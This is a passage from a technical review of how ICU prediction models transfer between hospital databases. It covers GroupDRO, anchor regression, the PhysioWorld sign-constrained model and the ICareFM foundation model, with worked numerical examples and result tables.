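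*GroupDRO* (group distributionally robust optimisation) concentrates on the site with the largest error. All sites start with equal weights. At each step, it multiplies each site's weight by e^(η · its error), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With errors fixed at 0.20, 0.25 and 0.45 and η at its default of 0.01, the weights after 1,000 steps would be about 7%, 11% and 82%. In practice, the error at the worst site falls as its weight grows, so the weights stay closer together.

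The table gives the average AUROC over the four test sites.

| Method | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled training | 0.818 | 0.795 | 0.747 |
| CORAL | 0.816 | 0.777 | 0.744 |
| VREx | 0.814 | 0.740 | 0.691 |
| Fishr | 0.744 | 0.690 | 0.590 |
| MLDG | 0.821 | 0.773 | 0.737 |
| GroupDRO | 0.825 | 0.798 | 0.740 |

GroupDRO was the only method that never did significantly worse than ordinary training. It did significantly better in two of 12 comparisons, but its average gain over all 12 was about 0.001. The researchers counted a difference as significant at p < 0.1, so a few of the 60 total comparisons would be significant by chance.

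VREx produced the largest single improvement, raising the AUROC for kidney injury in Bern from 0.683 to 0.754, but it lowered the AUROC on eICU from 0.804 to 0.656. A hospital could only find out whether VREx would help by testing the model on its own outcomes, and a hospital that has those outcomes has better options than VREx.

Part of the poor showing may come from the set-up. The researchers tried only ten random settings for each model, which is few for methods with extra settings to tune, and they chose among them by performance on the training sites. Three training sites also give a method little evidence about which patterns hold everywhere. More sites would help, but they would help ordinary pooled training too. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues within eICU, the best of 12 existing methods improved on ordinary training by just 0.006. (Anchor regression, which the next section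 covers, is another method of this kind.)

### When the new hospital has some data of its own

The results change when a method can use patient data from the new hospital. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) moved sepsis models between Bern and each of the two American databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, and gave them between 5% and 100% of the target site's training data.

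The researchers began by measuring how much the databases differ. In a statistical test of 48 variables, the two American databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, differed significantly from each other in 29, and each differed from Bern in fewer (18 and 19). But a significance test on very large samples detects tiny differences. When the researchers measured the size of the differences, only seven variables differed by a medium or large amount between MIMIC-IV and eICU, compared with 16 to 18 between Bern and the American databases.

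A model trained elsewhere helped mostly when local data were scarce. A convolutional network trained on eICU scored 0.689 in Bern without any adjustment. A network trained on 5% of Bern's own data scored 0.567, but with half of the data it reached 0.699 and with all of it 0.748. In MIMIC-IV, a model trained on 10% of the local data did better than the model from Bern.

The amount of local data also affected how well methods like CORAL worked, which align the model's internal summaries of data from the two sites. With about 20% to 50% of the target data, these methods gave the steadiest gains, 3% to 8% in AUROC over retraining or fine-tuning a transferred model. With 10% or less, fully retraining the outside model on local patients worked best. Fine-tuning, the usual choice in earlier studies, did worse than the alternatives throughout. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning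 models in healthcare*, which compared a European university hospital with MIMIC-IV, also concludes that outside data help only when local data are scarce. In that study, simple models such as logistic regression transferred more reliably than complex ones.

### How typical these losses are

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies that used machine learning to predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 (14.7%) tested a model on patients from another hospital, though the share had risen to 23.9% by the end of the period covered.

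On average, the AUROC fell by 0.037 at the new hospital, with an interval of 0.027 to 0.052. About half the models lost more than 0.05, and individual results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. The average loss is below 0.05 because the reviewers used a statistical method that gives less weight to extreme results. Models for death lost about as much as models for other outcomes, unlike in the four-database study.

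The review's average loss of 0.037 is small compared with the losses of 0.1 to 0.2 in some of the transfers above, and the choice of databases may explain much of the difference. Of the 84 studies, 70 used MIMIC or eICU, and 36 used no other database. Only seven used the Amsterdam data, and three used the Bern data. In the four-database study, the average loss was 0.036 when models were moved between MIMIC-IV and eICU, almost exactly the review's figure, and 0.105 in all the other transfers. The match could be a coincidence, since the review covers many outcomes and types of model, but its average probably reflects moves within the United States more than moves between countries.

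The 0.037 may also be too low because researchers who test a model elsewhere may have designed it to transfer, so the untested 85% could do worse. In 5.5% of cases, the AUROC rose by more than 0.05 at the new hospital, which suggests that outcomes were easier to predict for the patients there. The reviewers therefore recommend that studies also report the score of a model trained only on the new hospital's data, and that they use measures besides the AUROC.

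Transfer results from different studies are hard to compare even when the studies use the same databases. On MIMIC-IV, Rockenschaub and colleagues' local sepsis model scored 0.816, and Tranchellini and colleagues' local convolutional network scored 0.750. The scores were 0.741 and 0.702 on eICU, and 0.785 and 0.748 on Bern's data. These gaps are as large as many of the losses from moving a model. The two teams defined the onset of sepsis differently, and Tranchellini and colleagues tested on later patients instead of a random sample.

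The *Yet Another ICU Benchmark* (YAIB) is meant to remove this source of confusion. According to *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025), it has one part that builds on ricu to select the patients, define the outcomes and extract the same variables from each database, and another that trains and tests the models. Any team can run a new model on the same patients with the same labels, so a difference in AUROC reflects the model and not the preparation of the data. The benchmark covers both MIMIC databases, eICU, Bern and Amsterdam, but no hospitals outside the United States and Europe.

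## Anchor regression and the value of outside data across nine databases

The five training methods in the previous section did almost no better than ordinary pooled training, but they learned from only three databases at a time. Londschien and colleagues tried a different method, anchor regression, on nine databases with about 400,000 patients and 10 million hourly observations. Six form the core: Amsterdam, Bern, Salzburg, eICU, MIMIC-IV and the older part of MIMIC-III. The researchers chose the other three in advance as the most unlike the core. NWICU, from Chicago, has sparser records, PICdb covers children, and Zigong covers only patients with a suspected infection.

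They trained on five core databases to predict for the sixth, and on all six to predict for each of the three dissimilar databases. The models predict circulatory failure within 8 hours, severe kidney injury within 48 hours, lactate level in 4 hours and creatinine level in 24 hours. Unlike the models of Rockenschaub and colleagues, these receive some treatments as inputs, so local prescribing habits can affect them directly.

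### Circulatory failure at nine sites

A patient has circulatory failure when lactate is above 2 mmol/l and either mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg or the patient is receiving treatment to raise it. An hour counts as positive if failure begins within the next 8 hours and the patient was stable or had no earlier failure. It counts as negative if no failure follows and at least one measurement in those 8 hours shows the patient to be stable. Other hours have no label, and the models neither train on them nor predict them.

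The rate of positive hours in the core databases ranges from 3.9% in Salzburg to 17.8% in eICU. The table also gives the share of patients with any labelled hour, calculated from the counts that Londschien and colleagues report.

| Database | Patients with a labelled hour | Share of all patients | Positive hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NWICU | 3,138 | 14% | 15.1% |
| eICU | 29,671 | 16% | 17.8% |
| MIMIC-III (older part) | 8,032 | 29% | 13.4% |
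| Amsterdam | 8,129 | 41% | 9.3% |
| MIMIC-IV | 30,149 | 46% | 13.2% |
| Zigong | 1,872 | 72% | 4.6% |
| Bern | 24,809 | 74% | 5.2% |
| PICdb | 10,341 | 82% | 1.2% |
| Salzburg | 19,802 | 93% | 3.9% |

Circulatory failure appears rarer in databases that can label more of their patients. A label normally requires a lactate result, and Salzburg seems to test almost everyone, while American hospitals probably test mainly the patients they are worried about. A typical lactate value is about 2.1 mmol/l in eICU and 1.4 in Salzburg, which fits this explanation but could also mean that eICU's patients are sicker. Either way, eICU's 17.8% rate of circulatory failure describes only its tested patients. Correcting a Salzburg model for that higher rate would be wrong for the five in six eICU patients who have no label.

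In the two Chinese databases, a missing blood pressure reading counts as normal. (The rule as printed seems to contain errors, since it gives stable patients a high lactate.) A child with a normal lactate and no blood pressure drugs therefore counts as stable even if nobody recorded the pressure. This adds negative hours and lowers the rate, so PICdb's 1.2% isn't comparable with Salzburg's 3.9%. The 65 mmHg limit is also meant for adults, and healthy infants often have lower pressures.

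The definition of kidney injury needed a similar change. In NWICU, PICdb and Zigong, a patient with low creatinine and no urine record counts as having healthy kidneys. The researchers used only stage 3 of the KDIGO criteria, the most severe, so their rates of 3.6% to 10.2% of hours are not comparable with those in the previous section.

### Links that come from treatment policy

The link between receiving a blood pressure drug and dying depends on local treatment policy, so it can vary widely between hospitals. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients. In each, 100 patients are gravely ill and 40% of them die, compared with 5% of the other 900. For simplicity, suppose the drug doesn't change anyone's chance of dying.

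Doctors at the first hospital give the drug to 80 of the gravely ill and 20 of the others. About 33% of these 100 patients die. At the second hospital, many patients receive it routinely after surgery, so 90 of the gravely ill and 450 of the others get it. About 58 of these 540 patients die, or 11%. A model trained at the first hospital that associates the drug with a 33% risk of death would predict about three times as many deaths among treated patients at the second hospital as actually occur.

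The data only partly capture how ill each patient is, so a model uses the drug as a clue to severity. Statisticians call this *hidden confounding*, because a cause that isn't fully recorded (severity) affects both an input (the drug) and the outcome (death).

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method of that name, which lets a developer choose a point between using every link from inputs to outcome and using only the causal ones. Causal links should hold anywhere, but keeping only those is hard to do and often too cautious, since a drug is a useful clue to severity wherever hospitals have similar policies on its use.

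### The penalty on mean residuals

The method needs an *anchor*, a variable that sorts the training data into groups that differ for outside reasons. In the main experiments, the anchor is the database. A *residual* is the actual outcome minus the predicted one. Anchor regression looks for the coefficients β that minimise

Σₑ [ Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + (γ − 1) · (1/nₑ) · (Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢβ))² ]

Here e runs over the databases, i over the observations in database e, and nₑ is the number of those observations. The first term is the sum of squared residuals. The second is (γ − 1) · nₑ times the square of the database's mean residual, so it is large when the model's predictions for a database are too high or too low on average. If γ = 1, the second term vanishes and the method is ordinary least squares. Increasing γ pushes the mean residual of every database closer to zero, even if predictions for individual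 patients become less accurate.

In an invented example, two hospitals have two patients each. The outcome y is lactate and the input x is the dose of a drug, both measured as differences from their averages. Doctors base the dose on how ill a patient is, but patients at hospital A all get one unit less and those at hospital B one unit more. The drug has no effect on lactate.

| Patient | Lactate y | Dose x |
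|---|---|---|
| A1 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| A2 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| B1 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| B2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Least squares gives β = 0.69. The residuals at hospital A are 1.15 and 0.23, with a mean of 0.69, and those at B are the negatives of these. The model predicts too little lactate for A's patients because their doses are low, and too much for B's. With β = 0.2, the residuals at A are larger, at 1.4 and −1.0, but their mean is only 0.2.

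With γ = 9, the first model has a loss of 2.77 from its squared residuals plus 8 × 1.92 = 15.34 from the penalty, or 18.1 in total. The second has a loss of 5.92 + 8 × 0.16 = 7.2, and no other coefficient gives a lower loss. The table shows the result of each choice at hospital C, which gives everyone three units more than average.

| γ | β | Squared error per patient at A and B | At C |
|---|---|---|---|
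| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 4.53 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 1.48 | 1.80 |
| extremely large | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The total penalised error at γ = 9 is 7.2, or 7.2 / 4 = 1.80 per patient, which equals the error at C. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that, for any linear model, the penalised error equals the worst error over all hospitals that differ in the same directions as the training hospitals, by up to √γ times as much. Here, A and B are one unit from average, so γ = 9 protects against differences of up to three units.

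The last row gives the causal answer, because the drug has no effect on lactate. This answer performs equally well everywhere, but even at hospital C it is worse than the compromise.

The theorem assumes that all relationships are linear, that nothing about the patients affects the anchor, and that the random part of the outcome is the same at every site. Unlike the older method of instrumental variables, it allows the anchor to affect the outcome or the hidden severity directly. The coefficients therefore can't be interpreted as causal effects, but this matters little for prediction.

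### A version with decision trees

Linear models miss interactions, such as a lactate value that means more when blood pressure is low. Londschien and colleagues therefore built *anchor boosting*, which adds up many small decision trees. It begins by predicting the average outcome for everyone and then repeats these steps 1,000 times:

1. Calculate each observation's residual and add (γ − 1) times the mean residual of its database. If a patient's residual is 0.4, the database's mean is 0.2 and γ = 4, the target is 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.0.
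2. Fit a tree with at most three levels of yes-or-no questions to these targets.
3. Set the value in each leaf (the end of a branch) so that the penalised error is as small as possible.
4. Add a tenth of the tree's output to the predictions.

An earlier proposal for anchor boosting left out the third step. In the researchers' own trials without it, training became unstable and failed whenever γ was 50 or more. For yes-or-no outcomes such as circulatory failure, the method uses a different measure of error but keeps the same kind of penalty.

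The robustness theorem does not cover trees, but they have one practical advantage at an unfamiliar hospital because their predictions stay within the range seen in training. A linear model extrapolates beyond that range, which is right if the true relationship is linear but can be badly wrong otherwise.

### Adapting the model to local patients

A hospital with some labelled patients of its own can refit the outside model instead of using it unchanged. For a linear model, Londschien and colleagues minimise

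Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + α · ‖β − β_outside‖²

where the sum covers only local observations. The second term is the squared distance between the new coefficients and those of the outside model. A large α keeps the model close to what it learned elsewhere, and a small one lets the local data decide.

Refitting a tree keeps its splits and changes only the leaf values. If a leaf's value is 0.30 in the outside model and 0.50 when estimated from local patients, and the outside value has a weight of 0.6, the new value is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.38. A leaf that no local patient reaches keeps its old value. Estimating one number per leaf takes far fewer patients than finding good splits, so this method suits small hospitals. The researchers choose the weight and γ by testing on parts of the local data left out of the refitting.

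### The size of the gains

With a well-chosen γ, anchor boosting lowered the squared error for creatinine by about 1% in eICU, Bern, MIMIC-III and NWICU, and by about 3% in PICdb. The linear version lowered it by 1% to 3% in Salzburg, Zigong and PICdb, and by less in eICU and MIMIC-III. Amsterdam and MIMIC-IV do not appear among the improved targets for creatinine in either version. For kidney injury, the AUPRC rose by about 1% at some sites and by about 4% in PICdb. Results for lactate and circulatory failure also improved at some sites, often the three that are unlike the rest.

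To judge whether a gain of 1% matters, Londschien and colleagues asked how many patients a local model would need to match the outside model. They trained models on random groups of 25, 35, 50 and more patients from the target database, and repeated this 20 times. For boosted models in MIMIC-III and linear models in eICU, Salzburg and Zigong, a local model needed about twice as many patients to match the best anchor model as to match a model without the penalty. Doubling the number of patients is expensive for a hospital, so a 1% gain can be worth having.

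PICdb, the children's database, had the largest gain in squared error, at 3%, but a local model needed fewer than 100 children to match the outside model, with or without the penalty. The researchers conclude that the method helps most where the target is most unlike the training data. This holds for PICdb when the gain is measured in squared error, but much less so when it is measured in numbers of patients.

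In a smaller test, *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) used data from 784 eICU patients in four regions of the United States to train linear models that predict average heart rate on the third day. When tested on 67 patients from MIMIC-III, neither anchor regression nor GroupDRO improved on ordinary pooled regression. With so few test patients, this is weak evidence against anchor regression.

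Shen and colleagues also point out that anchor regression protects only against shifts in averages. If one hospital's residuals are +3 and −3, their mean is 0 and they add nothing to the penalty, even though the model does badly there. Shen and colleagues' own method, DRIG, penalises total error instead of mean residuals. It minimises the error at the easiest site plus γ times the average amount by which the sites' errors exceed it. If three sites have errors of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.45, the average excess is 0.10, so with γ = 5 the quantity to minimise is 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70. DRIG beat pooled regression on the 67 patients, although the data did not meet one of its main assumptions.

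### Choosing γ

In theory, γ should match how much the new hospital will differ from the training hospitals. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) describes γ as a multiple of the differences seen in training. It also suggests leaving out one training site at a time and choosing the γ whose worst result across the left-out sites is best.

Londschien and colleagues left out one core database at a time and chose the γ with the best average result. This γ was usually between 1 and 4, which is reasonable for another core database but too small for the three databases unlike the core ones. Choosing γ by the worst result would not clearly help, because that result might come from a hospital whose patients are harder to predict rather than from one with different practices.

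A developer could instead set γ by guessing how unusual the new hospital is, but the best γ also depends on ordinary regularisation, the penalty that keeps coefficients small. When the researchers made that penalty ten times stronger in the linear model, the best γ fell to about a tenth of its previous value. They know of no theory that explains this, and they found no clear similar pattern for trees.

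The gains above are therefore the most the method can offer, and a hospital without outcome data might not get them. A good γ improves on an ordinary model by about 1%, so a poor choice of γ could cancel the gain.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

The assumption that the random part of the outcome is the same in every database is clearly false here. Prediction errors differ between databases by much more than the penalty can change them, so the sites with the largest errors do not necessarily have the largest shifts.

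Londschien and colleagues also deliberately broke the rule about anchors. They replaced the database label with diagnosis codes, which staff typically assign at the end of a stay, so the codes depend on what happened to the patient. They also tried the patient's identity, and a combination of the database with admission type, insurance, ward and year. For lactate, the linear version could still improve on ordinary regression in Salzburg, NWICU and PICdb with each of these anchors.

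The researchers read this as a sign that the method is robust, which would help hospitals without a perfect anchor. But it also makes it less clear why the method works. If grouping by patient works about as well as grouping by hospital, the gains may not come from removing links that treatment policy created. The penalty could be helping more generally, for example by discouraging any model that is consistently wrong about a group. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) argues that developers should work out how a shift arises before choosing a method, because each method has its own assumptions. In the nine-database study, anchor regression worked in places where its assumptions fail, so checking them would not have predicted where it helps.

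### Three regimes

How much a hospital should rely on outside data depends on how many patients of its own it has. Londschien and colleagues compared an outside model, a refitted one and a purely local one as the number of local patients grew, and found three regimes:

- With very few local patients, the outside model works best unchanged. Refitting to so few people adds more noise than information.
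- With more patients, refitting the outside model works best.
- With many patients, a model trained only on local data works best, and the outside data add nothing.

The study defines the value of the outside data as the number of local patients at which a purely local model catches up with the unchanged outside model. For Amsterdam, Bern, eICU and the two MIMIC databases, this was about 1,500 to 15,000 patients, depending on the task. The outside data stopped helping at roughly 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. Between those points, a refitted model still beat a local one because it used both sources. The estimate for ICareFM, a large pretrained model covered in the next section, was similar, at several thousand local patients.

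An ICU that admits 1,000 patients a year would need between 18 months and 15 years of records to match the outside model. It would need at least ten years of records before it could ignore outside data, and practices might have changed since the oldest ones. Refitting an outside model is therefore the sensible choice for most single hospitals. Tranchellini and colleagues saw the same pattern with one outside database at a time, though they needed less local data to outperform the outside model.

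The outside data were worth far less for PICdb, equivalent to only about 100 local children for predicting lactate or creatinine. Salzburg differed the most from the other core databases, about as much as NWICU did. This may be partly because the comparison counts patients instead of hours. Each labelled patient in Salzburg supplies about 57 labelled hours for circulatory failure, compared with 10 in eICU, so a model needs fewer Salzburg patients to learn the same amount. The two databases differ much less in creatinine tests, so this would explain only the results that depend on lactate.

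The upper limits are also less certain than the lower ones. Amsterdam has about 17,000 patients available for training, and only eICU and MIMIC-IV have more than 50,000. Where a database had too few patients to show where the lines cross, the researchers estimated the crossing point by extending a fitted curve.

### Fixing the direction of drug effects

Anchor regression uses differences between databases to infer which links are unreliable. Pharmacology already establishes some links, such as that noradrenaline raises blood pressure. Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, built this kind of knowledge into a model called PhysioWorld, which predicts nine vital signs at the next time step from the patient's history and planned treatments.

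An ordinary model can learn the opposite of a drug's true effect. Doctors raise the dose of noradrenaline when blood pressure is falling, so high doses and low pressures occur together in the records, and a model may learn that the drug lowers blood pressure. Xu, Konz and colleagues tested this by setting recorded doses to zero and checking which way the predictions moved. Predictions from three general forecasting models moved in the direction expected from pharmacology 36% to 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. PhysioWorld's predictions did so 86% of the time.

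The model uses 70 rules about 28 drugs. Each gives only a direction, such as "propofol lowers the breathing rate", because the size of an effect varies between patients and is hard to learn from records. At each step, PhysioWorld does the following:

1. It predicts the patient's next state with the recorded doses, and again with those doses set to zero.
2. It takes the difference as the effect of the drugs.
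3. It translates this effect into vital signs and sets any part that contradicts a rule to zero.
4. It adds the corrected effect to the prediction without drugs and carries the result forward.

For one vital sign with effect y, the correction is

Π(y) = σ · max(σ · y, 0)

where σ is +1 if the drug raises the vital sign and −1 if it lowers it. Suppose the model predicts a mean pressure of 66 without noradrenaline and 62 with it. The effect is −4 and σ is +1, so the corrected effect is 0 and the prediction becomes 66. An effect of +3 would stay as it is. If the patient is also receiving propofol, which lowers blood pressure, the rules disagree and the model applies neither.

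The researchers divided patients with circulatory disease in MIMIC-IV by age, type of disease, years of admission, and dose of blood pressure drugs or sedatives. They trained models on one group and tested them on the others. For the two dose tests, the groups were the quarter of treated patients with the lowest doses and the quarter with the highest. The table shows the typical prediction error, averaged over the nine vital signs in their own units.

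| Model | No shift | Age | Disease | Years | Blood pressure drugs | Sedatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 10.57 | 10.86 | 11.07 | 10.86 | 10.83 | 10.91 |
| Chronos-2, a pretrained forecaster | 8.88 | 9.55 | 9.12 | 8.86 | 11.70 | 11.35 |
| Causal Transformer | 9.08 | 9.72 | 9.30 | 9.05 | 10.45 | 10.28 |
| PhysioWorld's network without rules | 7.95 | 9.34 | 10.68 | 9.46 | 11.15 | 11.60 |
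| Rules applied only to the final prediction | 7.92 | 8.55 | 8.40 | 8.20 | 9.65 | 9.38 |
| PhysioWorld | 7.95 | 8.41 | 8.26 | 8.15 | 9.42 | 9.21 |

PhysioWorld had the lowest error under every shift, 8% to 12% below that of the best outside competitor, and the rules did not increase error when there was no shift. CORAL, which did not help in the four-database study, also did poorly here.

Changes in dosing seem to increase error more than changes in patients, and Xu, Konz and colleagues attribute this to models that learned the wrong drug effects. But Chronos-2 was not trained on these patients, so a change in dosing between training and test groups cannot affect it. Its error still rose from 8.88 to 11.70 in the test with blood pressure drugs, so patients on these drugs may just be harder to forecast. For the other models, the comparison with the first column is also uneven because they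 trained on about 15,000 admissions for that column and 1,200 to 3,300 for the shifted tests.

Applying the rules only to the final prediction achieved about nine tenths of the average gain over the network without rules. PhysioWorld's extra advantage was between 0.05 and 0.23, and was largest for the blood pressure drugs. In four other patient groups, from MIMIC-IV, MIMIC-III and a surgical database from Seoul, the extra advantage under a shift in sedative dose was too small to distinguish from chance.

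The content of the rules matters. Skill, the fraction by which a model reduces the error of repeating the last value, was 0.20 with the correct rules, 0.05 without any and −0.06 with every rule reversed. When the researchers estimated the rules' directions from hospital records instead, only 48% agreed with pharmacology, and skill was 0.005. The rules applied to only 13% of the scored readings, so much of the gain must be indirect, probably because the corrected state feeds into later steps and into training.

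Each of these shifts occurs within a single database. The same rules worked in Boston and Seoul, but the researchers trained a new model for each, so the study does not show how PhysioWorld performs when a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere. The approach also suits some tasks better than others. Noradrenaline raises blood pressure, but there is no such simple rule for whether it makes a particular patient more or less likely to die, and many of the models in earlier sections predict death.

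## ICareFM, a model pretrained on data from three continents

Anchor regression and PhysioWorld both limit what a model can learn. A simpler idea is to leave the training method unchanged and add data from more hospitals. As with pooled training, the hope is that a model trained on data from enough hospitals will rely on what sick patients have in common. Large language models improved largely by growing and training on more text, and Londschien and colleagues describe the same strategy as an alternative to their own.

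*A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (Burger, Chopard and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a model named ICareFM. A *foundation model* is a large model trained once on broad data and then used for many tasks. ICareFM should therefore work in hospitals that supplied none of its data, and on outcomes it was not trained to predict.

### The data and the drugs

The first version of ICareFM appeared in August 2025. It was trained on 650,000 stays in the United States, several European countries and China, according to *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*. These records cover more than 4,000 patient-years and over a billion measurements, or about two days per stay and 700 measurements per day. By August 2026 the researchers were working with 16 datasets and over 1.1 million stays, according to an announcement by CAIM (2026), a centre for medical AI in Vienna, of a talk by Moritz Fuchs,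 one of ICareFM's developers.

ICareFM's pretraining data is spread unevenly across the three continents. The model grew out of the collection in *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, which has about 583,000 stays after processing. About 83% of them are American, 14% European and 3% Chinese. More than half come from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data, mainly because the collection includes 178,000 visits to its emergency department. Some of the hospital's patients appear twice because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both cover 2008 to 2012.

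Many earlier transfer studies left drugs out of the inputs because prescribing habits differ so much between hospitals. The ICareFM group included them because a drug dose shows how the doctors judged the patient's condition, and tried to make doses comparable. Of the collection's 141 variables, 55 describe treatments. For 12 important drugs and drug classes, including noradrenaline and propofol, the researchers calculated the rate at which each was given. For most of the others, they recorded only whether the patient received them.

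One hospital might store noradrenaline as 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute for an 80 kg patient, and another as 0.48 milligrams per hour, though both equal 8 micrograms per minute. The researchers had to find 64 entries for this drug, 41 of them in eICU. They then replaced each rate with its rank among all recorded rates, using 0 for no drug, so that a few extreme doses would not dominate.

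Some differences remain after harmonisation. Levosimendan, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, has entries in the Bern, Salzburg and Zigong databases but none in the American ones. *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* also plots the harmonised data with one point for each time step, placing similar time steps close together, and the points cluster by hospital. The model must therefore learn to ignore differences that are still clear in its inputs.

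### What pooling achieved in 2024

Before ICareFM, the same group tested how well pooling alone worked by training ordinary models on every database except one and evaluating them on the one left out. The table gives AUROCs for boosted decision trees, which usually did best, though the neural networks were often only 0.01 or 0.02 lower. "Outside" is the pooled model trained without the database in that row.

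| Tested on | Death within 24 hours: local | Outside | Circulatory failure within 8 hours: local | Outside | Kidney failure within 48 hours: local | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 0.973 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.945 | 0.898 | 0.880 |
| eICU | 0.958 | 0.922 | 0.960 | 0.952 | 0.856 | 0.822 |
| Bern | 0.945 | 0.928 | 0.926 | 0.915 | 0.937 | 0.932 |
| Amsterdam | 0.959 | 0.913 | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.962 |
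| Salzburg | 0.888 | 0.844 | 0.916 | 0.888 | 0.908 | 0.900 |
| PICdb (children) | 0.903 | 0.796 | 0.968 | 0.875 | 0.789 | 0.685 |
| Zigong | 0.922 | 0.724 | 0.935 | 0.890 | none | none |

In the first five databases, the outside model scored on average 0.032 lower than the local one for death and 0.012 lower for kidney failure. In the four-database study by Rockenschaub and colleagues, the equivalent gaps were 0.036 and 0.071. Much of the drop in the kidney gap comes from Bern, where the earlier pooled model scored 0.683 for kidney injury and the local model scored 0.826. The newer model almost matches the local one there.

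More varied data may be part of the reason, but the task also changed. The newer models predict 48 hours ahead instead of six and take drug doses as input. Only 1% to 7% of hours are positive, which suggests the label covers only severe kidney failure, as in the study by Londschien and colleagues. Severe failure is probably harder to miss in the records, or to record by mistake, than the mild cases that Rockenschaub and colleagues included.

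Kidney models also transferred especially well among Bern, Amsterdam and Salzburg. The researchers attribute this to the time step, which was five minutes for these three databases and an hour for the others. All three are also European, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the time step from that of the region.

Training on varied data did not prevent losses on the two unusual databases. In predicting death, the outside model lost 0.107 on the Chinese children and 0.198 in Zigong. The Zigong figure is doubtful because the label marks 43% of hours there as within a day of death, although only about 6% of patients died. The loss on the children is easier to believe, since the pool contains few other children and most of what a model learns from it about normal heart rates and blood pressures is wrong for an infant.

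As in the four-database study, training on pooled data worked about as well as training on the best single source, and a hospital couldn't know in advance which source that would be. Across 26 combinations of task and target, the tree models trained on pooled data scored on average 0.002 below the best model trained on one other database.

Pretraining helped more clearly when some local data was available. The researchers trained a recurrent network on all the databases except Bern's, then continued training it on growing numbers of Bern's patients. It outperformed networks trained from scratch until the local data reached tens of thousands of admissions, nearly all that Bern has. It also at least matched boosted trees trained on the same local patients.

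### Learning when something will happen

The 2024 networks learned one labelled task at a time. ICareFM has a *self-supervised* objective, which means that the training targets come from the records themselves, as with SafeICU's hidden tokens. The objective is also *time-to-event*. The model learns when something will happen, where most ICU models learn only whether it will happen within a fixed number of hours. Training of this kind generally works as follows, here with a rise in lactate as the event:

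1. Choose an event that software can find in the records, such as lactate passing 2 mmol/l.
2. Pick a moment in a stay, give the model everything recorded up to then, and divide the future into intervals of, say, two hours.
3. Have the model estimate a *hazard* for each interval, which is the probability that the event happens then if it has not happened before.
4. Compare the hazards with what happened, and adjust the model's parameters so that the actual course becomes more probable.

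Suppose the model predicts hazards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the next four intervals, and lactate rises above 2 in the third. The model gave this outcome a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162, so its error is −ln 0.162 = 1.82. If the patient had instead left the unit after four hours with normal lactate, the probability would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the error 0.21.

A model that predicts events within eight hours can't use the second patient's last four hours without assuming what happened to the lactate level afterwards. A time-to-event model can learn from the recorded hours without that assumption, which is an advantage in databases with many short stays, such as Amsterdam's.

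The same hazards also give the risk over any period. In this example, the chance of high lactate is 1 − 0.81 = 19% within four hours and 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 55% within eight.

*A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* reports that ICareFM can predict outcomes absent from its training (*zero-shot* prediction). One way to do this is to combine predictions the model can already make. Circulatory failure requires low blood pressure (or treatment for it) and high lactate, so a model that predicts both has most of what it needs to predict circulatory failure. But combining the two risks requires an assumption about how they are related. If a patient has a 30% risk of low pressure and a 40% risk of high lactate, the risk of both is 12% if the two are independent and 30% if low pressure always comes with high lactate. For a sick patient, the risk is probably somewhere in between.

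Self-supervision removes the need for doctors to label cases, but local practice still affects the targets. Lactate passes 2 in the records only when somebody measures it, so the event will tend to appear later in a hospital that tests rarely than in one that tests often, or not appear at all. Training on both kinds of hospital exposes the model to such differences, but does not identify which kind a new hospital is.

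### Local patient equivalence

To compare ICareFM with local models, Fuchs and the other developers report the *local patient equivalence*, the number of labelled local patients that a hospital would need to train a model as good as ICareFM. Londschien and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ICareFM, calculated nearly the same measure for their own models. They interpolate on a logarithmic scale between the training set sizes they tested.

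In this invented example, a hospital has trained its own model on groups of five sizes.

| Local patients | AUROC of the local model |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.810 |
| 1,000 | 0.830 |
| 2,000 | 0.850 |
| 4,000 | 0.865 |
| 8,000 | 0.875 |

An outside model's score of 0.840 is halfway between the scores in the second and third rows. Halfway between 1,000 and 2,000 patients on a logarithmic scale is about 1,400, so the outside model performs about as well as a model trained on 1,400 local patients.

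The measure becomes less precise as local models stop improving. If this outside model's true AUROC could be 0.005 higher or lower, its equivalence lies between about 1,200 and 1,700. The same uncertainty gives a range of 4,000 to 8,000 for an outside model that scores 0.870.

The result also depends on how good the local model is. If the hospital used a weaker method that scored 0.01 lower at every training-set size, it would need 2,000 patients to reach 0.840, and the outside model would look better without having changed. The comparison should therefore use the strongest local model available, which in the 2024 benchmark was usually boosted trees trained on hand-made summaries of each patient's history.

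### The square-root rule

The more outside data ICareFM is pretrained on, the more local patients a model trained only on local data should need to match it, but with diminishing returns. Londschien and colleagues cite a rule from the ICareFM work that quadrupling the outside data gives the same gain as doubling the local data.

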